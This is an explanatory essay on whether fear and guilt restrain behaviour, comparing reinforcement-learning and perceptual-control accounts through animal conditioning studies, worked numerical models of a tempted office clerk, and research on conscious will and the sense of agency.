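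Two-factor theory can explain both results. A blow at the first bite makes the dog afraid of approaching the meat. If the blow comes fifteen seconds later, the dog is well into its meal, so it becomes afraid of whatever it notices then, such as the taste in its mouth and the half-empty bowl. When this second dog is next alone with the meat, it feels little fear as it approaches and much more once it has eaten.

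Distress after an act can therefore be a poor sign of restraint before it. Someone who took the dogs' misery after eating as a sign of conscience would have picked the ones that gave in soonest. Likewise, scolding a small child hours after he hits his sister might make him feel terrible after each time he hits her, without making him less likely to do it again.

A simpler explanation is that a delay makes it harder to tell what the punishment is for. This explains why the dogs gave in sooner, but it does less to explain why they were upset afterwards. In some experiments on rats, a signal that filled the gap between the act and a delayed shock made the shock about as effective as an immediate one. People can say what a punishment is for even after a much longer delay, so fifteen seconds probably matters far less for them than for dogs. Greater severity may also make up for some delay. Cohen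 (1968), in *Punishment*, combined delays of up to 28 seconds with shocks of different strengths. At every delay, the effect increased with shock strength over some range, gradually in some rats and abruptly in others.

The dogs' distress may not be guilt. For *Disambiguating the "guilty look"*, Alexandra Horowitz had owners tell their dogs not to eat a treat and then leave the room, and she varied what the owners knew about what had happened while they were away. Scolding made the dogs look guiltier, especially if they had obeyed, but disobeying did not. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton varied whether the dog had eaten forbidden food and whether any evidence was left, and neither affected the guilty look.

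Solomon's dogs were alone when they ate the forbidden food, so nobody was scolding them. But they may still have been afraid of being hit with the newspaper, and that fear does not require any thought of having done wrong.

### A learner that stops too soon to find out

The same kind of learning can occur in a simple calculation with no emotion in it. Suppose a learner stores a value for each act and always chooses the act with the higher value. After each act, it moves the stored value part of the way towards the payoff it received:

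new value = old value + learning rate × (payoff − old value).

An act has always yielded a reward of 4, so its stored value is 4, while abstaining yields 0. Then somebody starts to punish the act every time, with a penalty of 10, so its net reward falls to 4 − 10 = −6. With a learning rate of 0.2, the stored value moves a fifth of the remaining distance towards −6 after each punishment.

| Punishment | Value before | Payoff minus value | Change | Value after |
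|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | −10 | −2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | −8 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.4 | −6.4 | −1.28 | −0.88 |

After the third punishment, the learner values the act less than abstaining, so it stops. If the punisher leaves town the next day, the learner won't find out, because it always chooses the option with the higher value and so never tries the act again. A single unpunished act would raise the act's value from −0.88 to about 0.1, and the learner would start again. People who design learning programs often avoid this problem by making the programs occasionally try an option that looks worse.

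A lighter punishment takes longer to work. If the punishment is 5, the learner stops only after eight punishments. If it is 3, the learner never stops, because the act still brings a net gain of 1. Slower learning also delays stopping. With a punishment of 10 but a learning rate of 0.05, the learner stops after ten punishments. Slow learning of this kind might partly explain the poor avoidance learning that researchers have found in some people with psychopathy.

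Whether a feeling restrains this learner depends on what the 10 stands for. If it is a fine, the learner need not feel anything. If it is remorse, then remorse has punished the act in the strict sense, though weaker remorse, with a penalty of 3, would not have stopped the learner. But when the learner abstains on the fourth occasion, it may feel neither remorse nor dread, because the stored value of −0.88 is enough to prevent the act. A past feeling can thus restrain an act even if the person feels nothing when the opportunity arises.

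The calculation models petty theft better than murder, because hardly anyone learns to avoid murder by committing it three times. This kind of learning could keep a person from committing a first murder only if the low value they had learned to assign to smaller harms, such as hitting, carried over to killing.

### Avoidance that outlasts the fear

If relief from fear keeps avoidance going, avoidance should die out after the shocks stop, because the warning signal should gradually stop causing fear and running away from it should then bring no relief. But many dogs in Solomon's laboratory kept jumping over a barrier at the signal for hundreds of trials after their last shock, even though they had come to look calm.

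Leon Kamin, Charles Brimer and Abraham Black (1963) measured this fear in rats. They recorded how far the warning signal disrupted the rats' lever pressing for food, assuming that a frightened rat presses less. Rats that had avoided the shock 27 times in a row showed less fear of the signal than rats that had avoided it nine times in a row, so fear had declined as avoidance improved.

Solomon and his colleague Lyman Wynne suggested that a practised dog may jump so quickly that fear has no time to build up, and that because the dog never stays to see what happens, its fear cannot fade completely. An experiment by Black supports the idea that escaping too soon prevents learning. According to *A History of Dogs as Subjects in North American Experimental Psychological Research*, Black paralysed trained dogs with the drug curare and presented the signal without any shock. After they recovered,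 these dogs stopped jumping much sooner than dogs that had been free to jump throughout.

Martin Seligman and James Johnston (1973) proposed that established avoidance does not depend on fear, though they did not deny that animals learn to fear the signal. In their theory, the animal prefers no shock to shock, and it expects no shock if it jumps and a shock if it stays. Each jump confirms the first expectation, but the animal never tests the second, so it keeps jumping however calm it becomes. Black's result fits this theory too, because the paralysed dogs had to stay and learned that staying brought no shock.

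Another problem for two-factor theory is that rats can learn avoidance without any warning signal. *Negative reinforcement as shock-frequency reduction* (Herrnstein and Hineline, 1966) describes an experiment in which rats received shocks at random times and could make them less frequent on average by pressing a lever. The rats learned to press, some faster than others, even though they had no signal for when to press and a shock could still come soon after a press. Herrnstein and Hineline proposed that a lower rate of shocks can reinforce avoidance by itself, without a frightening signal for the animal to escape.

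A defender of Mowrer can reply that the whole box frightens the rat and that pressing the lever brings some relief because fewer shocks tend to follow. Such relief probably does matter in some cases. *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* reports experiments where rats had no warning before a shock, but pressing a lever produced a signal that marked a period of safety. The results suggest that the safety signal itself reinforced avoidance. But if defenders infer fear and relief whenever an animal learns to avoid something, they can't also use learned avoidance as evidence for their account. They need an independent measure of fear, like the one Kamin and his colleagues used, and in that work fear and avoidance did not vary together.

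A man who once avoided theft because he feared prison may keep avoiding it after he stops being afraid. A pill that calmed him would then make no difference. Convincing him that the police had stopped investigating theft might change his behavior if he still avoided theft because he expected to go to prison, but it might not if avoiding theft had become a habit.

### Whether the fear has to be felt

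The behaviourist B. F. Skinner rejected the idea that fear restrains people, although he thought that consequences shaped almost everything they do. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he called the emotions excellent examples of "fictional causes" of behaviour. On his view, a charging bull and a man's past experience cause him to run and his heart to pound, but his fear does not cause him to run. Saying that it does explains nothing, because his running is a large part of our evidence that he is afraid.

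Strict behaviourism therefore does not support the explanation "fear stopped me". Skinner would have asked what happened after the person's previous thefts, and would have regarded "fear stopped me" as no better an explanation than "I decided not to". People who cite conditioning to prove that feelings control behaviour and that agency is a fiction cannot claim Skinner's support for the point about feelings.

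Skinner also doubted that punishment had lasting effects. In an experiment he reported in 1938, rats that no longer received food for pressing a lever got a slap on the paw when they pressed it. They pressed less for a while, but the total number of presses before they gave up was unchanged. Solomon replied that this was true only under some conditions. Depending on its strength, an electric shock could rouse an animal, suppress a response briefly, partly suppress it permanently, or eliminate it. Solomon had the stronger argument, but the fact that punishment can have lasting effects does not show that a feeling produces them.

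Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist who spent years studying how rats learn to react to signals of danger, raised a different doubt. He argues that the brain circuits he studied, including the amygdala, detect threats and control defensive reactions such as freezing, but don't produce the conscious feeling of fear. In his view, people feel afraid when other processes, largely in the cortex, interpret the situation and their bodily reactions to it. One argument for this is that people's bodies can react to a threatening image shown too briefly for them to notice, even though they report no fear. In 2016, LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine added that the distinction between defensive reactions and the feeling of fear might explain why drugs that make rats less timid often do little for anxious people.

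Michael Fanselow, who also studied defensive behaviour in rats, rejects the division into two systems. He and Zachary Pennington argued in 2018 that a single fear system, centred on the amygdala, produces the defensive behaviour, the bodily changes and the feeling. They treat what people say about their fear as one more imperfect measure of that system. Measures of the same thing often disagree, so a racing heart without reported fear does not prove that there are two systems. Fanselow and Pennington also objected that treating verbal reports as the standard for fear would set psychiatry back, because people are often poor judges of their own internal states.

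If LeDoux is right, a drug could remove the clerk's feeling of dread without making her less reluctant to reach into the bag, because the circuit that holds her back would still be working. If Fanselow is right, anything that greatly reduced her dread would probably act on the whole system and make her bolder too. Even then, something other than the unpleasantness itself might have stopped her.

Cushman and colleagues' findings on pretend violence fit either view. Performing the violence rather than watching it affected people's blood vessels but did not reliably affect the feelings they reported. LeDoux could say that the defensive reaction occurred without the feeling, and Fanselow could say that the questionnaire measured the feeling poorly.

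### Habits and plans

Researchers who design learning programs distinguish two ways of choosing an act. A model-free learner stores a value for each act based on how well it has turned out in the past. It chooses by those values, much as in habit, without representing what the act will lead to. The learner that stopped after three punishments is model-free. A model-based learner does something closer to planning. It has a model, which may be wrong, of what each act leads to, and uses it to choose the act with the best likely results. Both seem to occur in the human brain, and real choices often mix them.

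Cushman (2013) illustrates such learning with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a star and receives a small penalty for each step. A model-free agent gradually learns which direction from each square has led to reward, while a model-based agent learns the layout and plans a route. If somebody blocks the usual path and tells both agents, the model-based agent immediately takes another route, but the model-free agent keeps walking into the obstacle until its stored values change.

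The same difference appears when the clerk's office camera breaks. Suppose that stealing pays her 4 and that punishment would cost her 10 and comes with probability p. If she plans, stealing is worth

4 − 10p

to her. With p = 1 this is −6, so she leaves the bag alone. When she hears that the camera has broken, p drops to 0, stealing is worth 4, and she steals that afternoon. A model-free clerk who has received three punishments still has a value of −0.88 for stealing, so the news does not tempt her. But if she had always got away with stealing, she would carry on after her employer installed a new camera, until punishment had taught her to stop. The planner would stop as soon as she believed that p was above 0.4, even if nobody had ever punished her.

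Cushman used this distinction to revise a popular theory of moral judgement. The theory began with two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people approve of diverting it to a side track where it will kill one person, but few approve of pushing someone in front of it to stop it. Some psychologists explained this difference as a conflict between an emotional aversion to pushing someone and the reasoning that it is better to save more lives.

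Cushman replied that each side of this contest needs both emotion and reasoning. Knowing that five is more than one moves people to act only if saving five also matters to them. People can object to pushing only if they recognise what kind of act it is. For example, they condemn a harm more when the agent uses his own bodily force or when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. Cushman proposed that the important difference between the two systems is what they assign value to. One values acts such as hitting, as a model-free learner does, and the other values outcomes such as a broken nose, as a model-based learner does. As Ayars (2016) summarises the proposal, people who hesitate over pushing are torn between valuing the five lives and disvaluing the act of pushing.

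Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) found evidence for the distinction by asking people how upset they would be by things such as stabbing a fellow actor with a fake knife on stage or seeing a footballer break his leg. People who were more upset by performing harmless acts that look violent were also more likely to condemn killing one person to save several, even when two years separated the sets of questions. Being upset by harmful outcomes predicted these judgements weakly or not at all, although it was related to empathic concern.

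Cushman also argues that valuing acts explains why people think it worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote. The victim dies either way, but only poisoning involves an act that people could be averse to. This is plausible, but people may also think that a poisoner is usually more determined to kill, or they may believe in a rule against killing. Like the study of stage knives, this evidence concerns what people condemn, and people can commit acts they condemn.

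The experiment with pretend violence comes closer to testing behaviour, and aversion to the act stopped almost nobody in it. In Cushman's view, people will fire a replica gun but refuse to fire a real one presumably because of the outcome they expect. If so, a habit-like aversion can be real and measurable even though concern about the result does most to prevent a killing.

### Reinforcement and purpose together

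Both kinds of learner use what computer scientists call reinforcement learning, because both learn from rewards and penalties. But a model-based learner also fits the agency account's description of a person, because it has a goal and chooses an act because the act will achieve that goal. The same choice can therefore come from reinforcement learning and be made for a purpose. This is still true if purposes are described as control loops, as some on the agency side prefer.

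A defender of the reinforcement account may reply that the planner's purposes must have an origin. Perhaps prison matters to the clerk only because confinement felt awful when she was a child. This may be true, but her purpose would still be real. Similarly, a carpenter who took up woodwork because his father praised his first stool still planes a board to make it flat.

The defender has a stronger case with habits. Suppose the clerk's colleague asks her to fetch £20 from the handbag. The clerk knows that she has permission and wants to help, but she may hesitate with her hand over the bag. Her reluctance serves none of her current purposes. If the agency side claims that learned reactions never make an agent behave in ways it has no reason to, her hesitation is a counterexample, and so is the rat that keeps avoiding a shock that no longer comes.

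Rolls (2018), in *What are Emotional States and Their Functions?*, links emotion more closely to goal pursuit than to habit. He defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce, which is compatible with the reinforcement account, but he thinks their main use is in pursuing goals. A frightened animal can try any action that might avoid the danger, including one it has never tried before, while a fixed habit provides only one response. After enough practice, he argues, an animal can carry out the habit almost automatically and without much emotion.

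On Rolls's view, fear might matter most to someone who faces a new temptation and has to find a way to escape it, and least to someone who has resisted the same temptation for years. Reducing both people's fear equally could then make the first more likely to give in without changing how the second behaves.

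## The agency account of feelings as signals

Unlike a planner, a thermostat can pursue a goal without a model of the world. It switches the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. This keeps the room near 20 degrees on a windy night, even though nothing in the thermostat represents the wind. William Powers, an American engineer who turned to psychology, thought living things work in broadly the same way. According to his perceptual control theory, set out in a 1973 book, people act to keep what they perceive close to a reference, the state they want to perceive.

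The computer scientist Richard Kennaway has defended this approach. In the discussion of his online essay *Without Models*, he argued that neither a thermostat nor a car's cruise control contains a model of its surroundings. Some readers objected that the designer's model must be part of the device. Kennaway replied that the designer had a model, but the finished device works without one.

If he is right, the reinforcement account is incomplete, because bad feelings and a cold calculation of consequences are not the only things that could restrain people. A man could stay on civil terms with his neighbour by correcting small departures from civility as he notices them, much as a driver stays in her lane. He could do this without feeling dread or estimating what would happen to him if he committed murder.

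### How the loop works

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, describes a control system as a device that keeps some measurable property of its environment close to a set value, despite other influences on it. A nail also keeps a plank in place, but he excludes nails because a control system has to draw on a source of energy. Three equations describe a simple loop:

error = reference − perception

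output = gain × error

perception = output + disturbance

The gain is how strongly the system reacts to an error, and the disturbance is everything else that affects the perception. Putting the equations together gives

perception = (gain × reference + disturbance) / (1 + gain).

Suppose a side wind would push a car 10 inches off its line if the driver did nothing. She wants to be 0 inches off, and her gain is 99. The car settles 10/(1 + 99) = 0.1 inches off its line. The error is −0.1 inches, so her steering contributes −9.9 inches and cancels nearly all of the wind's effect. If the wind's push doubles, the car settles 0.2 inches off and her steering contributes −19.8 inches.

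Someone who could not feel the wind would see a driver turning the wheel for no apparent reason while the car went straight. Defenders of the theory therefore say we should look for a person's purposes in the results she keeps constant, because her actions vary with disturbances that an observer may not notice. *A biopsychosocial model based on negative feedback and control* says that the gap between the goal and the current perception directs action, and that the goal alone does not. For example, a mother who wants her son to be safe grips his hand beside a road and lets go of it in a park.

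Kennaway used a simulation to show how badly correlations can mislead people about such systems. He held the reference at 0, let the disturbance vary smoothly at random, and ran the controller for 1,000 simulated seconds. The output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although neither affected the other except through the perception. The output and the perception, which affected each other directly, had a correlation of 0.002. When he let the reference vary too, the correlation between the output and the error was −0.002, although only the error directly drove the output.

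If feeling bad is an error signal, a survey on guilt might find no relation between how bad people feel and how they act, even if the feeling drives their actions. Whether the relation disappears depends on the kind of controller. In the three equations above, the output is always 99 times the error, so the two correlate perfectly. In Kennaway's simulation, the error sets how fast the output changes, so the output at any moment reflects accumulated errors. We don't know which of these is closer to human guilt, if either is. A weak correlation between guilt and good behaviour is therefore poor evidence that guilt has no effect, which should worry supporters of the agency account as much as its opponents.

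### Where feelings fit

Powers used a hierarchy to connect simple control, such as steering a car, with moral restraint, such as refraining from murder. In this hierarchy, higher systems act by setting the references of lower ones. According to *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery*, he put variables such as honesty and self-worth near the top and the perception of motion near the bottom, and he eventually described eleven levels, largely through introspection. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) describes Powers as most convincing on low-level functions such as muscle tension, where sensors in the tendons give feedback to the spinal cord.

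The higher levels are easier to doubt, because anyone can name a reference after the event. If a man hits his neighbour, saying that he wanted to perceive a bruised neighbour explains nothing. We can test such a claim by disturbing the supposed perception and checking whether the person cancels the disturbance. If a clerk controls how honest she is, then giving her too much change should lead her to hand some back.

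People who accept the theory can still disagree about where a feeling belongs in the loop. *The Take Control Course*, which describes a therapy group based on the theory, gives the sense of having let a friend down as an example of an error. It also gives keeping one's anxiety at zero as an example of control, and in that case the feeling is the perception the person is trying to keep at its reference. If guilt is an error about how a person has treated a friend, she gets rid of it by treating the friend better, but if guilt itself is what she controls, a drink or a good excuse may work just as well.

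On the agency account, a bad feeling reveals a conflict. Conflict has a fairly exact meaning in perceptual control theory: two control systems pull the same perception towards different reference values.

Suppose one part of the clerk's mind wants her to take £0 from the handbag, because she wants to be honest, and another wants her to take £10, because she has a bill to pay. If each system has a gain of 99 and nothing else affects the amount, she takes

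(99 × 0 + 99 × 10) / (1 + 99 + 99) = £4.97.

Neither system reaches its goal, and both produce very large outputs, about −493 from one and about +497 from the other. Alone, the second would need an output of only 9.9 to bring her to £9.90. The people who traded money against shocks in FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment also ended up between generosity and greed, though many other theories predict a compromise.

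Suppose somebody makes the clerk feel guiltier, which doubles the gain of the honest system. She takes £3.32 instead of £4.97, but each system works about a third harder. If she finds another way to pay the bill, the second reference disappears and she takes nothing. This supports the agency side's advice to look for the conflict, because resolving it does far more good than adding guilt. It also contradicts the claim that a bad feeling is useful only as a prompt, since the extra guilt prevented a third of the theft.

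Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, two psychologists who also built their theory around feedback loops, placed feelings elsewhere. In their account, which they set out in several works including *Control Processes and Affect* (2012), a second loop monitors how quickly the first is reducing its error. Roughly,

feeling = actual rate of progress − expected rate of progress.

Suppose the clerk has taken £100 and is secretly repaying it, expecting to manage £20 a week. In the first week she returns £30 and feels good, although she still owes £70. The next week she returns only £5 and feels bad, although she owes less than before. The bad feeling prompts her to try harder, and the good feeling lets her ease off.

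On this theory, a feeling is a poor guide to how much harm someone is doing. A burglar who expects to cut down by one break-in a month but cuts down by two may feel pleased with himself, while a scrupulous person may be miserable over one unkind remark. Besides acting as a signal, the feeling changes how hard the person tries.

The evidence for a separate speed signal is less clear. *Examining how different social account timings influence stress resolution* reports an experiment on people's stress after a breach of the unwritten understanding between an employee and an employer. How quickly the matter seemed to be resolved had no significant effect on recovery. But the researchers measured perceived speed only by asking participants afterwards whether the explanation they received had been timely, and the answers may have reflected when the experimenters chose to give it. Because the test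 was weak, the null result should not count for much against Carver and Scheier.

### Making someone else feel guilty

If people control how guilty they feel, then an accusation is a disturbance that they act to counteract. Suppose an accusation would raise a man's guilt by 10 units if he did nothing, but he wants to feel none and responds to each unit of guilt with 99 units of effort (a gain of 99). His guilt settles at 0.1, and he exerts 9.9 units of effort to keep it there. If the accuser doubles the pressure, the man's guilt rises only to 0.2, while his effort rises to 19.8.

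The equations do not specify what that effort consists of. He could stop doing what the accuser objects to, apologise and carry on, decide that she is a hypocrite, or go out when she is at home. If stopping would take 6 units of effort, apologising 2 and staying away 1, and each would remove the guilt equally well, he will stay away. Doubling the pressure makes him stay away more. If she is his wife and staying away would take 20 units, he will apologise. He will stop what she objects to only when that becomes the easiest way to stop feeling guilty.

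Kennaway gives other examples of interventions that misfire this way. If someone warms a thermostat with a candle, the room gets colder, because the thermostat responds to the temperature at its own sensor. When the British National Health Service set a target for how soon patients should see a doctor, the target was met by not letting patients book more than four weeks ahead, and they waited just as long as before. Paying a worker more for each piece may increase or reduce output, depending on what the worker wants. A worker who wants only £400 a week can then earn it by making fewer pieces.

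The candle example also suggests a risk in comforting people who have done wrong. A friend who tells the clerk that she is a good person and that everyone takes a little may reduce her guilt without returning any of the money. If guilt was prompting her to pay it back, she may stop repaying it.

The reinforcement account also predicts that people will avoid their accusers, since the relief strengthens avoidance. The two accounts differ when the accuser changes her methods. If a man has been leaving by the back door to avoid her and she starts telephoning, the reinforcement account predicts that he will keep using the back door, because that is the habit he acquired. The agency account predicts that he will stop answering the phone, even if nobody has ever rewarded him for that, because he is trying to control his guilt.

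Defenders of guilt have a well-known counterexample in Mohandas Gandhi's campaign against British rule in India. In May 1930, his followers walked up to the Dharasana salt works in rows, and police beat them with steel-tipped clubs. They did not raise their arms to protect themselves. Newspapers around the world printed an account by the American reporter Webb Miller. Most people in Britain already thought it wrong to club unresisting, civilised people, so nobody had to persuade them to feel guilty. On this view, their guilt hastened India's independence.

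The example fits perceptual control theory better than it first seems to. As *To Mix or Not To Mix?* explains, Powers held that a process inside the organism sets its reference, so an outsider cannot set it directly. But an outsider can change what a person perceives. The British reader of Miller's story already had a standard for how police should behave. Learning that the police in India were not meeting it produced an error in his own control system.

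This explains why people who cite Gandhi tend to add that guilt works only on standards a person already holds and acts on. Someone who opposes abortion will not feel guilty when told that he is violating women's autonomy, because he does not see abortion as a question of autonomy. A person may also agree in principle that she should give nearly all her money to charity, but in practice only expect herself to do her part. She gives something, stops feeling guilty, and avoids anyone who asks for more.

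Therefore, unless guilt moved the British, Gandhi's campaign does not refute the claim that making people feel bad never achieves anything, and guilt's role is hard to establish. India became independent in 1947, after a war that had left Britain deep in debt. The campaign also involved boycotts and mass arrests, which made India more expensive to govern. And readers of Miller's story could conclude that British rule was less benevolent than they had thought, and vote accordingly, without feeling guilty.

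Guilt probably contributed, but the conditions were unusually favourable, and an angry sister-in-law usually has none of them. The standard was widely shared, the victims gave nobody an excuse for hitting them, and the newspapers made the beatings hard to ignore.

### Whether a signal can also restrain

The obvious objection to the claim that feelings inform people without pushing them is that information helps cause people's actions if it changes what they do. A thermostat's sensor only supplies information, but the room's temperature depends on it, because the heating stops responding to the cold if we cut the sensor's wire.

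The objection is correct, and the loop shows how large the dependence can be. Suppose temptation alone would lead the clerk to take £10 a week, but she wants to take nothing and corrects herself only in response to a pang of guilt at what she takes. With a gain of 99, she takes £10/(1 + 99), or 10p a week. If a drug halved the pang, the gain would fall to 49.5 and she would take £10/(1 + 49.5), or about 20p. If the drug removed the pang, she would take the full £10.

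| Strength of guilt | Amount taken (gain 99) | Amount taken (gain 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | £0.10 | £5.00 |
| Halved | £0.20 | £6.67 |
| None | £10.00 | £10.00 |

Under the definition of restraint used in this dispute, guilt restrains her in every row where she has any. Yet if a researcher halved the guilt of someone with a high gain, she would take only 10p more, and the researcher might conclude that guilt hardly matters. The same treatment would increase theft much more in someone with a low gain, even though guilt had been preventing less of her theft. A small effect from partly dulling a feeling therefore does not show that removing it would be safe.

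The two sides still disagree about whether the clerk needs the feeling to correct herself. If she can see the money in her hand and knows that taking it is wrong, she may correct herself just as well without the pang, as a driver without a speedometer can judge her speed from the hedges going past. In that case, the feeling informs her but does not restrain her, since removing it would not change what she does. The agency account is most plausible for people who have another source of the same information, and least plausible for someone who notices that he has hurt others only when he starts to feel bad.

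The two accounts also differ on whether the unpleasantness matters. If a feeling works as information, rather than as a push, it should lose its influence once a person decides it is irrelevant. Teper, Tullett and colleagues found this effect when they led people to blame their arousal on something else, but those people were only predicting whether they would cheat. By contrast, people who know that their fear of flying is irrational often still refuse to board the plane.

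Feelings may both inform people and push them to act. *“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn’t so bad”?* draws on affect-as-information theory, which holds that people use their feelings as evidence of how well a task is going, and that this evidence then affects their motivation. So the claim that feelings inform and do not push treats two things that can both be true as alternatives. The agency account is useful for its claim that a feeling's effect depends on what the person wants and what he can do about it, so the same guilt can lead one man to apologise and another to move house.

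### The case against conscious will

Some defenders of the reinforcement account reply that purposes are irrelevant because agency is an illusion. The best-known scientific support for a similar view comes from the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who argued in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) that the experience of willing an act does not cause it.

In a 1999 experiment by Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, two people moved a computer cursor together over pictures of small objects, using a board mounted on a mouse. One of them was secretly working with the experimenters. The real participant heard words such as "swan" through headphones, and on some rounds the partner forced the cursor to stop on the swan. Participants then rated how much they had intended the stop. They claimed more intention when they had heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they had heard it thirty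 seconds before or one second after. Wegner concluded that people infer that they willed an act when a fitting thought comes just before it and they see no other cause.

The experiment is good evidence that the feeling of willing can be wrong, but the experimenters had to arrange a shared movement in which it was hard to tell who was doing what. Errors under those conditions do not show that the feeling is never right, just as mistaking a stranger for a friend at a distance does not show that people never recognise their friends.

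A second line of evidence comes from Benjamin Libet, who asked people to move a finger whenever they liked and to note on a fast clock when they decided to. Electrical activity in the brain began to build before the reported decision. Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs (2011), in *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?*, reply that an earlier cause does not rule out a later one. In an analogy they borrow from the philosopher Alfred Mele, someone lights a bomb's fuse with a match, but the bomb would not go off unless the fuse then burned. Libet thought the conscious self could still stop an action the brain had begun. If so, consciousness might matter more for stopping actions than for starting them, although a decision to stop presumably has earlier causes in the brain too.

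Baumeister and colleagues also reviewed experiments that randomly assigned people to think different things. In one, students who imagined themselves studying hard and answering the questions did better in a real exam, while those who imagined getting a high grade did not. In another, all the women who made a specific plan for when to examine their breasts did it, compared with about half of those who had the same goal but no such plan.

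These results are strong evidence against the idea that conscious thought reflects the processes that produce behaviour but does not influence them. They are weaker evidence that consciousness itself affects behaviour, because an instruction to imagine something may also change unconscious processes. They also do not support the claim that feelings affect behaviour. Baumeister and colleagues set aside simple awareness, such as the experience of a sensation, and describe the evidence that emotions directly cause behaviour as weak and ambiguous.

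Wegner compared the experience of will to a compass reading, which does not steer the ship. But a compass reading can affect a ship's path if something uses it. An autopilot, for example, compares the reading with the chosen course and moves the rudder. The experience of will might have no such effect on action, but the comparison does not establish that.

The argument would also undermine the reinforcement account. Dread and remorse are conscious experiences, and brain activity presumably comes before them as well. If earlier brain activity makes an intention powerless, it makes dread and remorse powerless too. Someone who says that agency is a fantasy because bad feelings control people needs a reason to treat intentions and feelings differently, and neither Wegner's cursor experiment nor Libet's clock experiment provides one.

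### Feeling in control and being in control

Fear and anger can affect how much control people feel they have. Christensen, Di Costa and colleagues (2019) tested this in *I just lost it! Fear and anger reduce the sense of agency*, using a bias in time perception. When people choose to press a key and it produces a tone, they tend to judge that they pressed it later than they did, closer to the tone. Many researchers treat the size of this shift as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* explains that people asked directly about it may say what they think the experimenter wants to hear.

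In two of the experiments, women pressed a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later, sometimes under the threat of a painful shock to the other hand. They received a few shocks early on, but the researchers analysed only the presses without a shock. In a third experiment, the researchers promised participants a £2.50 bonus for reacting quickly to a colour change, then told them every time that they had been too slow and had lost 25p. The shift towards the tone was smaller when the women were afraid (p = 0.049 in the first experiment and 0.065 in the second) and when they were angry (p = 0.040).

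These results are fragile. Each experiment had only twenty participants, and one of the three missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The frustrating rounds made participants only mildly angry. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated their anger at 0.8 in those rounds and 0.1 in the others. The frustrating rounds also had money at stake, which may have distracted people from the clock. Warren (2019), in *People's sense of control over their actions is reduced*, points out that the experiments did not also make participants happy, so any strong emotion might have the same effect. Christensen and colleagues reply that two earlier studies found a stronger sense of agency in highly aroused people.

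Even if the effect is real, it does not show that fear or anger made anyone lose control. The women chose when to press the key throughout, and the researchers assume that their presses were as voluntary as ever. Christensen and colleagues write, "*Feeling* less responsible does not necessarily *make* one actually less responsible." Related research found that financial losses also weaken the perceived link between an act and its result. Takahata, Takahashi and colleagues (2012), in *It's Not My Fault*, attribute this partly to a judgement people make after the event. A loss that someone learns about after pressing a key cannot have reduced her control over pressing it.

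People can feel in control of something they don't control. Wegner and Wheatley's participants, for example, felt some responsibility for stops that their partner had forced. People can also exercise control without feeling it, as when an experienced driver steers well while thinking about dinner. Perceptual control theory suggests measuring control by disturbing the result and seeing whether the person corrects for it, without asking how it feels. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, likewise defines control as achieving intended results despite disturbances that would otherwise prevent them.

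In England and Wales, a person who kills after losing self-control may be guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. Christensen, Rödiger and colleagues (2024), in *Volition and control in law and in brain science*, explain that the loss of control must result from fear of serious violence, a justifiable sense of having been seriously wronged, or both. The defence also requires that a person of the same sex and age with normal self-restraint might have reacted similarly, and it fails if the killer acted out of a considered desire for revenge. The law therefore treats fear as a possible cause of killing, while the reinforcement account usually presents it as preventing killing.

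Christensen and colleagues think that severe and immediate threats can set off reactions that nobody can control voluntarily, whereas anger engages more of the brain systems involved in reasoning and self-control. The keypress experiments do not test this, because a possible shock to the hand is far less threatening than an attacker with a knife. Everyday observation may be more informative about anger. A man may say that he lost control while shouting at his wife, but if he lowered his voice when the neighbours came to the door, he was still adjusting his behaviour to get the result he wanted.

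## Anticipated guilt as a cost of acting

People who act to get the results they want can also act to avoid results they don't want, such as feeling guilty. Suppose, as before, that stealing from the handbag is worth 4 to the clerk and that punishment would cost her 10 and comes with probability p. If r is the guilt she expects to feel afterwards, stealing is worth

4 − 10p − r

to her. If she expects 6 units of guilt, stealing is worth −2 even when the office camera is broken and p is 0, so she leaves the bag alone.

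She can make this judgement without feeling anything at the time, so a drug that calmed her would not change her decision. Her expectation of guilt restrains her whether or not it is accurate. A friend who convinced her that she would have forgotten the theft by dinner might change her mind, even if the friend was wrong. If somebody secretly removed her capacity for guilt in the morning, she would still leave the bag alone in the afternoon, because she would still expect to feel guilty.

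*Anticipated guilt and going against one's self-interest* (2021) describes six studies, with 2,988 participants, of people's reluctance to ask for the return of money they have lent. In the first, most participants from three countries said they sometimes did not ask because asking would make them feel guilty. In later studies, people who expected more guilt were less willing to ask, but guilt had less influence when more money was at stake, as we would expect if people weigh guilt against money. Some participants may have cited guilt because it sounds better than wanting to avoid an awkward conversation. The lenders were also entitled to their money, so expected guilt can restrain people from doing things that are not wrong.

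### Emotion as feedback

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007) made anticipated emotion central to a general theory in *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*. They argue that conscious emotion is mainly useful for learning, and reject the popular view that its main function is to cause behaviour directly, as when fear makes someone run. They distinguish conscious emotions, which build up slowly and usually involve bodily arousal, from automatic affect, a twinge of liking or disliking that can come and go in a fraction of a second. Someone who met a tiger and waited to feel afraid before running might not survive. On their view, the twinge gets him moving, and the full fear may arrive when he is already running or safe. He learns from that fear, so the next time he approaches the tiger's meadow, he feels a twinge before he sees any tiger.

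In *Does Emotion Cause Behavior (Apart from Making People Do Stupid, Destructive Things)?*, Baumeister, DeWall and colleagues use guilt to illustrate the theory. A person hurts somebody, often without realising it, and feels guilty when he sees the result. He goes over what happened, imagines what he could have done instead, and draws a lesson. When a similar situation comes up, a twinge of guilt reminds him how he would feel if he did the same thing again, and he does something else.

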